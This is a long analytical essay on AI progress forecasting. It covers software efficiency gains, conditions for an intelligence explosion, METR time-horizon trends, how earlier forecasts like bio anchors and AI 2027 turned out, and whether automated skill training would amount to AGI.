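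### Software gains that do not compound

Forecasters usually multiply software gains from year to year, so a threefold gain every year becomes a 729-fold gain after six years. Nesov objects that many gains help only the models being trained at the time. A filter for web text might triple the efficiency of this year's small models, and a better set of practice problems might triple next year's progress on contest mathematics. A company training a far larger model for office work could get little from either, and would not get the ninefold gain that comes from multiplying them.

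His evidence is a test that directly compared two versions of the transformer, the network design behind language models. Researchers trained the original and an improved version from six years later on the same data. The newer version was about five times as efficient, which works out to 1.3 times per year. The test left out one important later improvement, so five is too low, but it is still far below 729. A critic replied that most recognised improvements, including the transformer itself, keep working at larger scales.

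Other gains compound only while compute grows. According to *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the innovations that help equally at every size together give less than a tenfold gain, which is under 10% of the total at the scale of 2025's largest models. The rest comes from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also credits a few such changes with much of the measured gain, and suggests that better data may explain most of the progress people attribute to algorithms.

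How much a compute slowdown matters depends on whether software progress slows with it. If compute growth falls from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold while software keeps growing 3.5-fold, horizons grow at 63% of their previous rate. If software growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth, horizons grow at 27% of that rate.

### Davidson's three stages

The case for acceleration uses the same scheme but lets capability feed back into labour. Davidson splits this feedback loop into three stages and considered in November 2026 what METR's assessment of Anthropic implied for each.

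The loop begins when more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson found this effect much stronger than he had thought. Anthropic's models had gained about as many index points as they would have in two years at the old rate, and this apparently added far more labour than he would have expected.

Next, the extra labour has to raise total research effort, which also needs compute for experiments. He changed his mind only slightly on this point. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although training compute did not grow any faster. That counts against the view that labour is nearly useless without more compute, but it doesn't test the milder view he finds more plausible, that scarce compute would cap progress at several times today's pace.

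Finally, more effort has to produce more capable models. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which suggests progress had become somewhat easier to make. Davidson raised his estimate of this link a little. He notes that people who doubt the first link should raise theirs more, since something must explain the faster progress.

He concluded that the evidence favours accelerating progress but could still go either way, and he was less confident than the AI Futures Project. Automating research would make progress much faster even if the feedback loop were too weak to keep accelerating it.

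### When the loop can sustain itself

Suppose AI systems do all the research and compute is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r, the return to research effort, is 1, the doubled workforce produces the next doubling of efficiency in the same time as the last one. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

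*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) had already argued that r might be high enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. With the average parameters behind those estimates, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, it becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

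The estimates of r are shaky. For two of the three fields, the uncertainty range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. If so, r would be lower with compute held fixed.

People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask what the loop requires before full automation. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They take r to be about 1, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points in turn double research effort. That requires roughly 15% more effort per point, the threshold given earlier. They found only 9% per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast after a rise of 16 points. Even at 9%, which is probably too high, a doubling of software efficiency raises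 research effort by only about 50%, so the loop cannot sustain itself.

An average over 16 points could hide a recent jump, but later figures don't clearly show one. Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 29 points in the year to October 2026. If AI's multiplier on labour rose from one to nine over that year, the high end of Cotra's estimate, it grew by about 8% per point, and labour is only part of research effort. If r were near 1.9, the requirement would also fall to about 8%, and the condition would be within reach.

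Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI progress could fail to feed on itself in two ways, and that measuring it with a single number obscures the second. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the work left to people will limit progress. It also has to do more work per chip on the tasks it already handles, because otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each improvement has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for growth to feed on itself. Tadepalli's baseline figures are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulated cases. Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about how fast efficiency is improving.

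The return of 3.45 may be too high. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its METR horizon, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The growth from GPT-5's horizon to 27 hours should then have automated 96% of what people were doing in August 2025. But AI led only 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March according to Chan and colleagues. That rise amounts to about a fifth of the remaining work per doubling. With the other baseline values unchanged, the return falls below 1 if each doubling automates less than about 23% of the remaining work, so it may be as close to 1 as the return for efficiency is.

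### Experiments and training runs take time

The main objection to both Tadepalli's model and the simple condition on r is that they leave out compute for experiments, which extra AI labour does not supply. OpenAI is estimated to have used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but companies use the same savings to train larger models. If a convincing experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the final run, the compute it needs grows with that run. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion in that case. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, compute for experiments largely stops being an obstacle. Nobody has settled which is true. The scale-dependent gains described above suggest that small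 tests miss a lot, although Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says such gains can support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the other assumptions.

Growth is also limited by how long improvements take to go once around the loop, which Ord (2026) studies as the "generation time" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If every generation takes a fixed time, growth can be faster than exponential, but capability cannot become infinite at any finite date, however large each improvement is. That would require generation times to shrink towards zero.

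Large training runs can take three months or more. Only about four could run in succession between November 2026 and December 2027, so a loop that depended on complete new models would have few chances to compound before the dates when straight-line trends reach Greenblatt's threshold. Companies can repeat the loop faster by updating an existing model with more post-training. Automated skill training would help most at this stage, since Cunningham and colleagues think post-training data may be suitable for automation and expect that AI could help design future RL environments.

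They also warn that the loop might speed up only narrow abilities. AI systems could become excellent at tuning code and training methods, where results are easy to score, while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Progress could even come in spurts. A program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double that efficiency, and once AI has made the improvements that are easy to score, the parts it can't improve limit overall progress.

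### What each mechanism does to the date

The dates below start from an 80% horizon of two hours in November 2026, the cautious end of the earlier range. The first threshold is Greenblatt's 24 hours. The second is a working year, in case automated skill training proves much harder than he guessed. In the row for 2029, the smaller delay applies if software growth continues unchanged, and the larger one applies if it slows as much as compute growth does.

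| Mechanism | Doubling time | 24-hour horizon | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | 3.6 months | December 2027 | November 2029 |
| The RL boost ends now | 7 months | 12 months later | 34 months later |
| Compute growth falls from 3.3- to 2.5-fold a year now, and software slows with it | 4.7 months | 4 months later | 11 months later |
| Compute growth falls from 3.55- to 1.4-fold a year in 2029 | 5.7 to 13.6 months from 2029 | No change | 6 to 27 months later |
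| AI labour speeds up research | Each doubling 10–20% shorter | 2 to 3 months earlier | 12 to 20 months earlier |

Nesov's slowdown comes too late to affect the 24-hour threshold. If progress lags compute by two or three years, the slowdown would barely affect the working-year threshold either, because the trend line reaches it in late 2029. An end to the RL boost is the greater risk to a forecast for 2027, because it would delay the 24-hour date by eight months even starting from a five-hour horizon.

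The last row assumes that progress speeds up by a given amount, and nobody has measured a speed-up of that size in METR's trend. The assumption is strong, since progress would be 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast by the time the horizon reached 24 hours. The date still moves little, because most of the wait comes before the speed-up has built up. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe would begin only after full automation, by which time AI systems would presumably already be training their own skills.

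Several of these mechanisms could act together. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months and AI labour shortened each later doubling by 10% to 20%, horizons would reach the 24-hour threshold between June and September 2028, six to nine months after the straight-line date.

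## How earlier forecasts from trend lines turned out

All of these dates depend on choosing the right slope, and forecasters have often chosen the wrong one. Since 2020, several have used AI trend lines to predict when specific events would happen, and enough time has passed to check their predictions. Each forecast combines two claims: that a measured quantity will keep growing at a certain rate, and that something will happen when it reaches a certain level. Either claim can be right while the other is wrong.

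### The biological-anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when AGI would arrive from growth in computing power. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra made five guesses at how many operations it would take to train an AGI, which she called biological anchors. For one, she assumed that an AGI needs about as much computing capacity as a human brain. For another, she added up all the calculation in every animal brain over evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She then took a weighted average of the guesses and worked out when effective compute would reach it.

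Her median date was in the 2050s. Scott Alexander reviews the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a check that John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data:

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she did not account for training runs getting longer and badly underestimated progress in algorithms. After five years at these rates, developers would have about 230 times as much effective compute as she assumed.

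If growth is treated as constant, the wait is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so replacing 3.6 with 10.7 shortens any wait by about 46%. The 33 years from 2020 to 2053 become about 18, which moves the date to around 2038. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI help with research, had a median of 2043, and Crox got 2030 from it with Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rates therefore explain roughly 13 to 15 of the 23 years between 2053 and 2030, though the forecast date itself can't be checked until AGI arrives.

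Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of six image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the oldest model halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 68% a year. She used 30% because she expected slower progress towards AGI, which researchers couldn't test their ideas on directly. The actual rate was 200%. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Her report also gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the report was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges.

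*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the whole method is at fault. On this view, averaging several guesses helps only if the people making them understand the subject, and the evolution anchor suggests they don't, since over 90% of its computation happens in nematode worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that dropping them barely changes the result. The critic compares this to an economist whose growth forecast looks sensible only because the Second Coming at one end offsets the arrival of aliens at the other.

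The criticism applies mostly to the threshold, which remains untested because nobody knows how much computation an AGI takes. Events have tested only the growth rate, where an ordinary mistake in one number caused most of the forecast error.

### METR's line and the forecasts for 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended METR's trend line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour, using the seven-month doubling time. They expected models to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Those dates are still ahead, but later measurements show how accurate the line has been so far. The comparison below puts it next to a line that doubles every four months, the rate some forecasters already saw in the data for 2024 and 2025. Both lines start at one hour in February 2025.

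| Model or date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Longest public horizon, November 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours | 27 hours |

By November 2026 the seven-month line was too low by a factor of 3.4 and would not have reached 27 hours for another year. The four-month line was too high by a factor of 1.4. Growth stayed roughly exponential, so the seven-month line's error came from fitting its slope to six years of data when the last year or so already looked different.

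METR's changes to its tasks affect the comparison but probably don't explain the miss. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Both are well short of the factor of 3.4 needed to explain the miss. He could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope itself.

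Late in 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR researcher informally polled colleagues about the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Those answers imply a median of about 22 hours. One reader objected that this was far above trend, and doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to only about ten hours. The staff forecast was closer than the trend. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, 1.2 times the implied median.

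Two questions are too few to tell much about anyone's calibration, and a new model could still pass 32 hours before the year ends. The respondents also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable number to report, because it had so few tasks longer than eight hours. METR did report one, but from a changed set of tasks.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast was closer still. Her median was 24 hours, about 11% below METR's November figure, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March she corrected this, guessing that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year if METR could measure it. Compared with the same November figure, the correction was too high by a factor of almost four.

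She had good reasons to revise it. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its old set would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. It was hard to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

The apparent reversal may come from the change of test. The figure rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, little more than one doubling in nine months, but METR's newer data show a doubling every 3.6 months. Either the February figure was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length. Growth at METR's rate from 12 hours would give about 70 hours in November and 95 at the end of December, close to Cotra's revised guess. Which of her two forecasts was better therefore depends on which tasks METR uses, and the near-perfect result for January is partly luck.

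### A sceptic's retraction

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 LessWrong post, criticised people who used METR's graph to argue that AGI would arrive before 2030. In 2026 the author added a note that this criticism looked wrong.

The post's main argument used METR's extrapolation. It held that important new ideas take people at least a month, and perhaps as long as a doctoral thesis, so an AGI would need a horizon in that range. With a horizon that doubled every seven months, the author expected human-level AI between mid-2030 and 2040. The same thresholds now give dates three to 11 years earlier. If a thesis takes four working years, or 8,000 hours, a horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months reaches a month in August 2027 and the length of a thesis around May 2029.

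The note doesn't specify which argument failed, but the clearest failure is a remark in the comments that progress had been slowing for a couple of years and might stall. The author also objected, correctly, that the trend line had few points, but it has since continued through many more. It is still unclear whether human-level AI needs month-long horizons.

When a commenter asked what would change the author's mind, the author mainly named new insights produced by AI, and also METR's results holding up. Both have happened, if the Millennium Prize problem that an AI system solved in 2026 counts as an insight. The author was right to ask for insights separately, because they are a real-world consequence of AI progress, whereas METR's results concern the trend line.

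### The AI Futures Model and the speed-up at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project's model directly forecasts how much AI speeds up AI research. In August 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

The size of the miss is easier to see with the simple rule from the August update, in which coding uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. For mid-November 2026, the rule gives an uplift of 1 + 2^(3/5), or about 2.5.

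By Cotra's method, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI requires a labour uplift of four to six. The rule would have forecast that uplift for between April and August 2027, five to nine months later than METR's result implies. The actual error may be larger, because AI probably helps more with coding than with research labour as a whole.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The actual overall speed-up is also uncertain. If it was only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the August forecast would look much more accurate.

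The project's older scenario, *AI 2027*, did better on this measure than the model that replaced it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. But the scenario's capability curve rose much too fast. It put the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes that August. Commenters on tdo's notes pointed out that models were at 75% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, when the scenario forecast 85% by the end of the month. Naam finds that the curve gives horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

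If METR is right about Anthropic, the scenario predicted gains in task length too early and the effect on research too late. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and that leading companies would be secure against organised criminals by mid-2026. The forecasters found no sign of a merger and judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not have that level of security. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though they now doubt the survey question they had chosen. On the measures they graded in August, they estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

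### Why a continuing line is weak evidence about its consequences

Suppose one forecaster thinks automated skill training needs an 80% horizon of 24 hours and another thinks it needs 2,000. Both expect the trend to continue. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(trend continues | 24 hours is enough) / P(trend continues | 2,000 hours are needed).

The two probabilities are about equal, so the fraction is about 1 and METR's November figure doesn't change the odds between the two thresholds. It brings both forecasters' dates forward, while a stalled trend would have pushed both back. They can learn which threshold is right only by watching what happens when the horizon reaches 24 hours.

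Models have already passed some lower thresholds. Early in 2026, the 50% horizon went beyond eight hours, or one working day. METR had warned that this would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists both AI's soaring revenue and its continuing struggle to run a business. This suggests that a day-long horizon is not enough for ordinary work, but it doesn't show whether three days is enough for building environments.

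AI agents might also handle long projects earlier than the usual thresholds suggest, because, as Cotra points out, long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several engineers can share a month of work on an online shop, but it is nearly impossible to split up an hour of debugging. She thinks that if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the parts, so that together they could make progress on projects of any length. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

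Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. When benchmarks rise quickly, these respondents' benchmark forecasts look right, which also lends credibility to their early dates for AGI. But as Epoch AI notes, someone with a late date need not expect slow progress on benchmarks. They might think that much work would remain even after AI systems reach high scores.

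### The trends that broke

Any list of famous trend lines overstates how often trends hold, because people tend to stop citing the ones that break. METR's graph, for example, is well known partly because it kept going up. Suppose forecasters follow ten trends, each with a 60% chance of staying straight for five years. On average, four will break. If people keep reprinting only the other six, the method will appear never to have failed.

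Alexander counts only two breaks in the history of AI, the faster growth of training runs from around 2010 and the faster growth of time horizons from around 2024, but there are others. Each main GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast for GPT-5 about 40 times too high. Someone watching only training compute would then have wrongly expected progress in capability to slow. Capability kept rising because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning and let models think for longer.

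Some apparent breaks in a trend are false. The sceptical LessWrong post took the small gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o as a sign that models without reasoning training had stopped improving at a time horizon of a few minutes. A commenter replied that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without reasoning training, had reached 18 and 28 minutes, compared with GPT-4o's nine. METR's line follows whichever model is in the lead, so it can stay straight while one company or training method falls behind.

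The clearest recent break from a trend line is in tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning first. Researchers fitted a trend to models from 2019 to April 2026 and forecast that the 50% horizon for such tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The paper's estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the test's tasks. But even its low end is above the seven minutes forecast for 2028, and the middle of the likely range is about three years ahead of the trend.

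## Whether automated skill training would amount to AGI

A correct date for automated skill training would also be a date for AGI only if the two are the same thing. Some definitions of AGI would include AI systems that could train themselves in any skill whose results a program can check, and others would not. People also disagree about the facts, mainly how much of the world's work such training could be used for.

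### What the definitions measure

OpenAI has long defined AGI by performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Patel used a stricter definition in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, requiring that an AGI be able to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that performance is hard to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

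Older definitions already included learning. According to the 2007 book that popularized the term, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), an AGI would be expected to learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was created. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By his measure, a system that needs a million practice attempts is less intelligent than one that needs ten, even if both end up equally good.

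According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over AGI, Anthropic defines AGI in terms of speeding up research. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is stricter because it requires AI that can replace the researchers.

One system can meet one of these definitions and fail another, as three imaginary cases show:

| System | Outperforms people at most work | Learns new work unaided | Can replace AI researchers |
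|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in every common occupation, but learns nothing between releases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learns like a bright school-leaver, but has no training for any job | No | Yes | No |
| Expert in AI research and little else | No | No | Yes |

People already disagree about whether existing systems are AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the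 whole internet first.

People may disagree about whether AGI has arrived because they are using different definitions, which better models alone will not reconcile. The disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AGI has not arrived, although Huxiu takes it as a sign of that. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based definition. It did not hold under the definitions based on skill acquisition and on a profile of mental abilities, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

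### The pipeline as the learner

The case for calling automated skill training AGI rests on treating a company's whole training pipeline as the learner. If AI systems ran all of it, the pipeline would be a general learner, even though no single model in it learned as a person does. Someone could give it an unfamiliar kind of work, and some months later its models would be able to do it.

The pipeline would need far more practice than a person to learn a skill, but might need less time. AI systems went from weak to expert in mathematics within a few years of companies starting to focus on it, while a person takes several times as long to make the same progress at school and university.

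A rough calculation suggests that covering the whole economy this way is affordable. It uses guesses of 1,000 occupations, 100 skills per occupation and 1,000 practice tasks per skill, which makes 100 million tasks. Paying people $200 to $2,000 per task to write them would cost $20 billion to $200 billion. If AI wrote the tasks, the main remaining cost would be compute, between $300 million at Nesov's estimate of $3 per task and $240 billion at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400. Even ten times the highest figure would be well below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year.

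Burnell and colleagues support part of this argument. They recommend testing a whole AI system, including its built-in tools and modules, because outsiders often can't separate the parts and because testing the model alone does not show how the product will perform. They admit that this has odd results, like concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. Their tests also put people and AI systems under the same conditions, so a pipeline that needed a three-month training run would fail a learning exercise that people finish in an afternoon.

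The pipeline might eventually pass such tests too, if each new skill required less training than the last. Models already improve at some tasks they weren't trained on, and Claude's progress at the video game Pokémon is a common example. With enough varied practice, a model might learn most new tasks from a few examples. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical obstacle could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might excel at whatever people put into a training environment but never transfer those skills to the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some transfer beyond the training tasks.

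### Patel's objection

Patel sees the same pipeline as evidence that AGI is not close. Companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People do not rehearse every program they might use before starting work. An employer can show them a task and correct a few mistakes, without building a training loop for each small part of the job.

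He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once and share the skill across all copies of a model. A company might therefore train such skills in advance even if its models learned well on the job, so the existence of the environments does not prove that the models can't learn that way. The evidence for his view is that models still need special training for so many ordinary tasks.

In December 2025, Patel also found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to give machines that ability. This part of his case has weakened, because AI systems have since solved famous math problems without learning as children do. Patel has also since shortened his forecasts.

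In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel later describes a speculative method he calls "dreaming". A model would watch how a particular user works, write RL environments that imitate that work, and update its weights by practising in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, did something similar on a small scale. It played dozens of imagined steps for every real one, so after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game it would probably beat a human novice. Dreaming would be automated skill training for a single user. If it worked, Patel and the pipeline's defenders would disagree mainly about how much real experience the model needed.

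### Nesov on AGI without rapid superintelligence

Nesov accepts that automated skill training could produce AGI, but doubts that superintelligence would soon follow. He thinks AI systems that trained themselves might become broadly capable, perhaps even at some frontier research, but that going far beyond human ability might require skills that are hard to practise automatically. He notes that human researchers have not had much success training such skills with RLVR either.

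These AGIs would take months instead of years to find the ideas that the available compute made easy. They would then have to wait for more chips, or spend about as long on the harder ideas as people would have. In *Sparks of RSI?*, Nesov reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that eventually goes far beyond modern civilisation, so he would not apply it to the process described here.

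An AGI that could do all its thinking in a data centre would still have to wait for the machines that make chips, and the wait could be long. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nesov estimates that adding a gigawatt of AI computing each year occupies about 3.5 of these machines, that 250 to 300 exist, and that there will be about 700 in 2030. If every machine worked on AI chips, the world could add 71 to 86 gigawatts a year now and 200 in 2030, an increase of less than threefold.

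His argument depends on AGIs being no better than people at finding the harder ideas. The evidence is mixed. The models that outperformed experts in TasteVal did so by combining known methods, but in mathematics AI systems have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI systems good at AI research would soon be good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed argues that AI systems that improved themselves against tests inside a data centre would get very high scores without becoming much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

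Reed thinks programming misled people about this because programs are text, so the internet holds an enormous record of the work itself as well as commentary on it. For most other work, it holds only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary without any games. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which Claude can write about well but doesn't play well.

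Reed argues that the usual proposed solution, better algorithms that let models learn from less data, does not help where the data do not exist. For instance, nobody has recorded a large number of fundraising negotiations step by step. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because a product's success depends on what millions of customers want, and they reveal this only when someone offers them the product. A perfect method for learning on the job would itself be hard to design without a varied supply of real problems to test it on.

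This is a strong argument against a sealed data centre, but AI companies are not sealed off, because their models already do work for customers. Reed allows for this and expects progress to come from deployment, and suggests that companies may take over whole industries to collect the data. One commenter replied that businesses would adopt AI first where that was easy, and that managers' feedback on its work could then be used to train it. Automated skill training would still spread, but how fast would depend on customers and what data they agreed to share.

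### A skill with a cheap check

A program can easily check whether an AI agent ordered a particular item from an online shop, yet AI has improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. Patel gives several reasons, including that an hour of video takes up as much of a model's context as a million tokens of text. His main reason is that a skill has to be easy to practice at scale, or "grindable", as well as easy to check. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of a codebase, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout.

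Automated skill training would remove this obstacle once AI systems could build accurate copies of websites and office programs. Patel expects AI systems to get much better at using computers when that happens. The best score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 long computer workflows, is only 44%, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page.

The pipeline could not train skills that its check doesn't test. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject many of the fixes that automatic graders accept, almost half of them in one comparison. More practice against the same tests would not teach a model to write code that maintainers want. Teaching that would require the maintainers' judgement, or a model that could imitate it reliably.

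### A skill whose results take years to judge

RLVR needs many attempts at the same task. To train a model to build a business, an AI company could start 16 businesses, but they would have different customers and staff. By the time the results came in, perhaps five years later, the market would have changed. A success would not show which of thousands of decisions had mattered. Patel makes the same point about winning elections and court cases.

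The pipeline could still train parts of the work. A program can check a sales forecast against actual sales, and a model can practise negotiating against another model. A model could also practise predicting verdicts from old court records, though these show only what happened after the argument the lawyer chose, not what would have happened after a different one. The pipeline could not directly train the judgement needed to coordinate these parts, such as when to stop saving money and hire.

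AI companies are betting that models will carry this judgement over from other training. After enough practice in varied environments, a model might learn a new business from experience as it went along, within one very long session. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, offers some encouragement. It gave five leading models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, which take human experts about 57 hours on average. Scores kept rising during the runs, and agents that built on their earlier attempts did better than agents that started afresh. The average score followed the curve

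S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is working time, S_max is the highest score the model would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. Among models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning has doubled about every three months.

However, agents in *EdgeBench* could submit their work to a hidden judge for detailed feedback many times in a run, while someone running a business gets no comparable feedback. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop is weak evidence, since many shops run by people also lose money. It would take a great many shops, over several years, to show whether AI judgement was improving.

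### A skill that exists inside one firm

The biologist who looked for macrophages on slides was using a skill partly specific to her laboratory. Patel thinks it would never pay to build a training pipeline for each such task. That is true at today's prices. If a skill needs 1,000 training tasks at $200 each, the total of $200,000 comes to 20 cents per person if a million people use the skill, but $40,000 per person if only five do.

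Automation changes this calculation more than any other in the dispute. If AI wrote the 1,000 tasks and training cost $3 per task, the laboratory would pay about $3,000. A cost of about $3 per task is plausible because judging a slide takes little time. At $2,400 per task, the estimate for long software jobs, the laboratory would still pay $2.4 million.

Even if training were cheap, the system would still need to find out what is correct. The biologist could label a few hundred slides, and the pipeline could probably do the rest. Other local knowledge, such as how a company's systems fit together, which colleague to ask and what usually goes wrong, has no labels, and feedback on it is rare and vague. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains its autocomplete model on what users do, but it draws on more than 400 million requests a day, all of which teach the model to predict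 which edits people accept. No single firm could supply that much data about its own habits.

A firm can also leave the model's weights unchanged and have its agents write down what they learn. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents improved this way using ordinary feedback from their work, and that one model's stored lessons also helped other models. This method should work well for facts and procedures. Patel doubts that it can build deep skill, and compares it to a series of students who each try a saxophone once and leave notes for the next beginner.

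### Continual learning in late 2026

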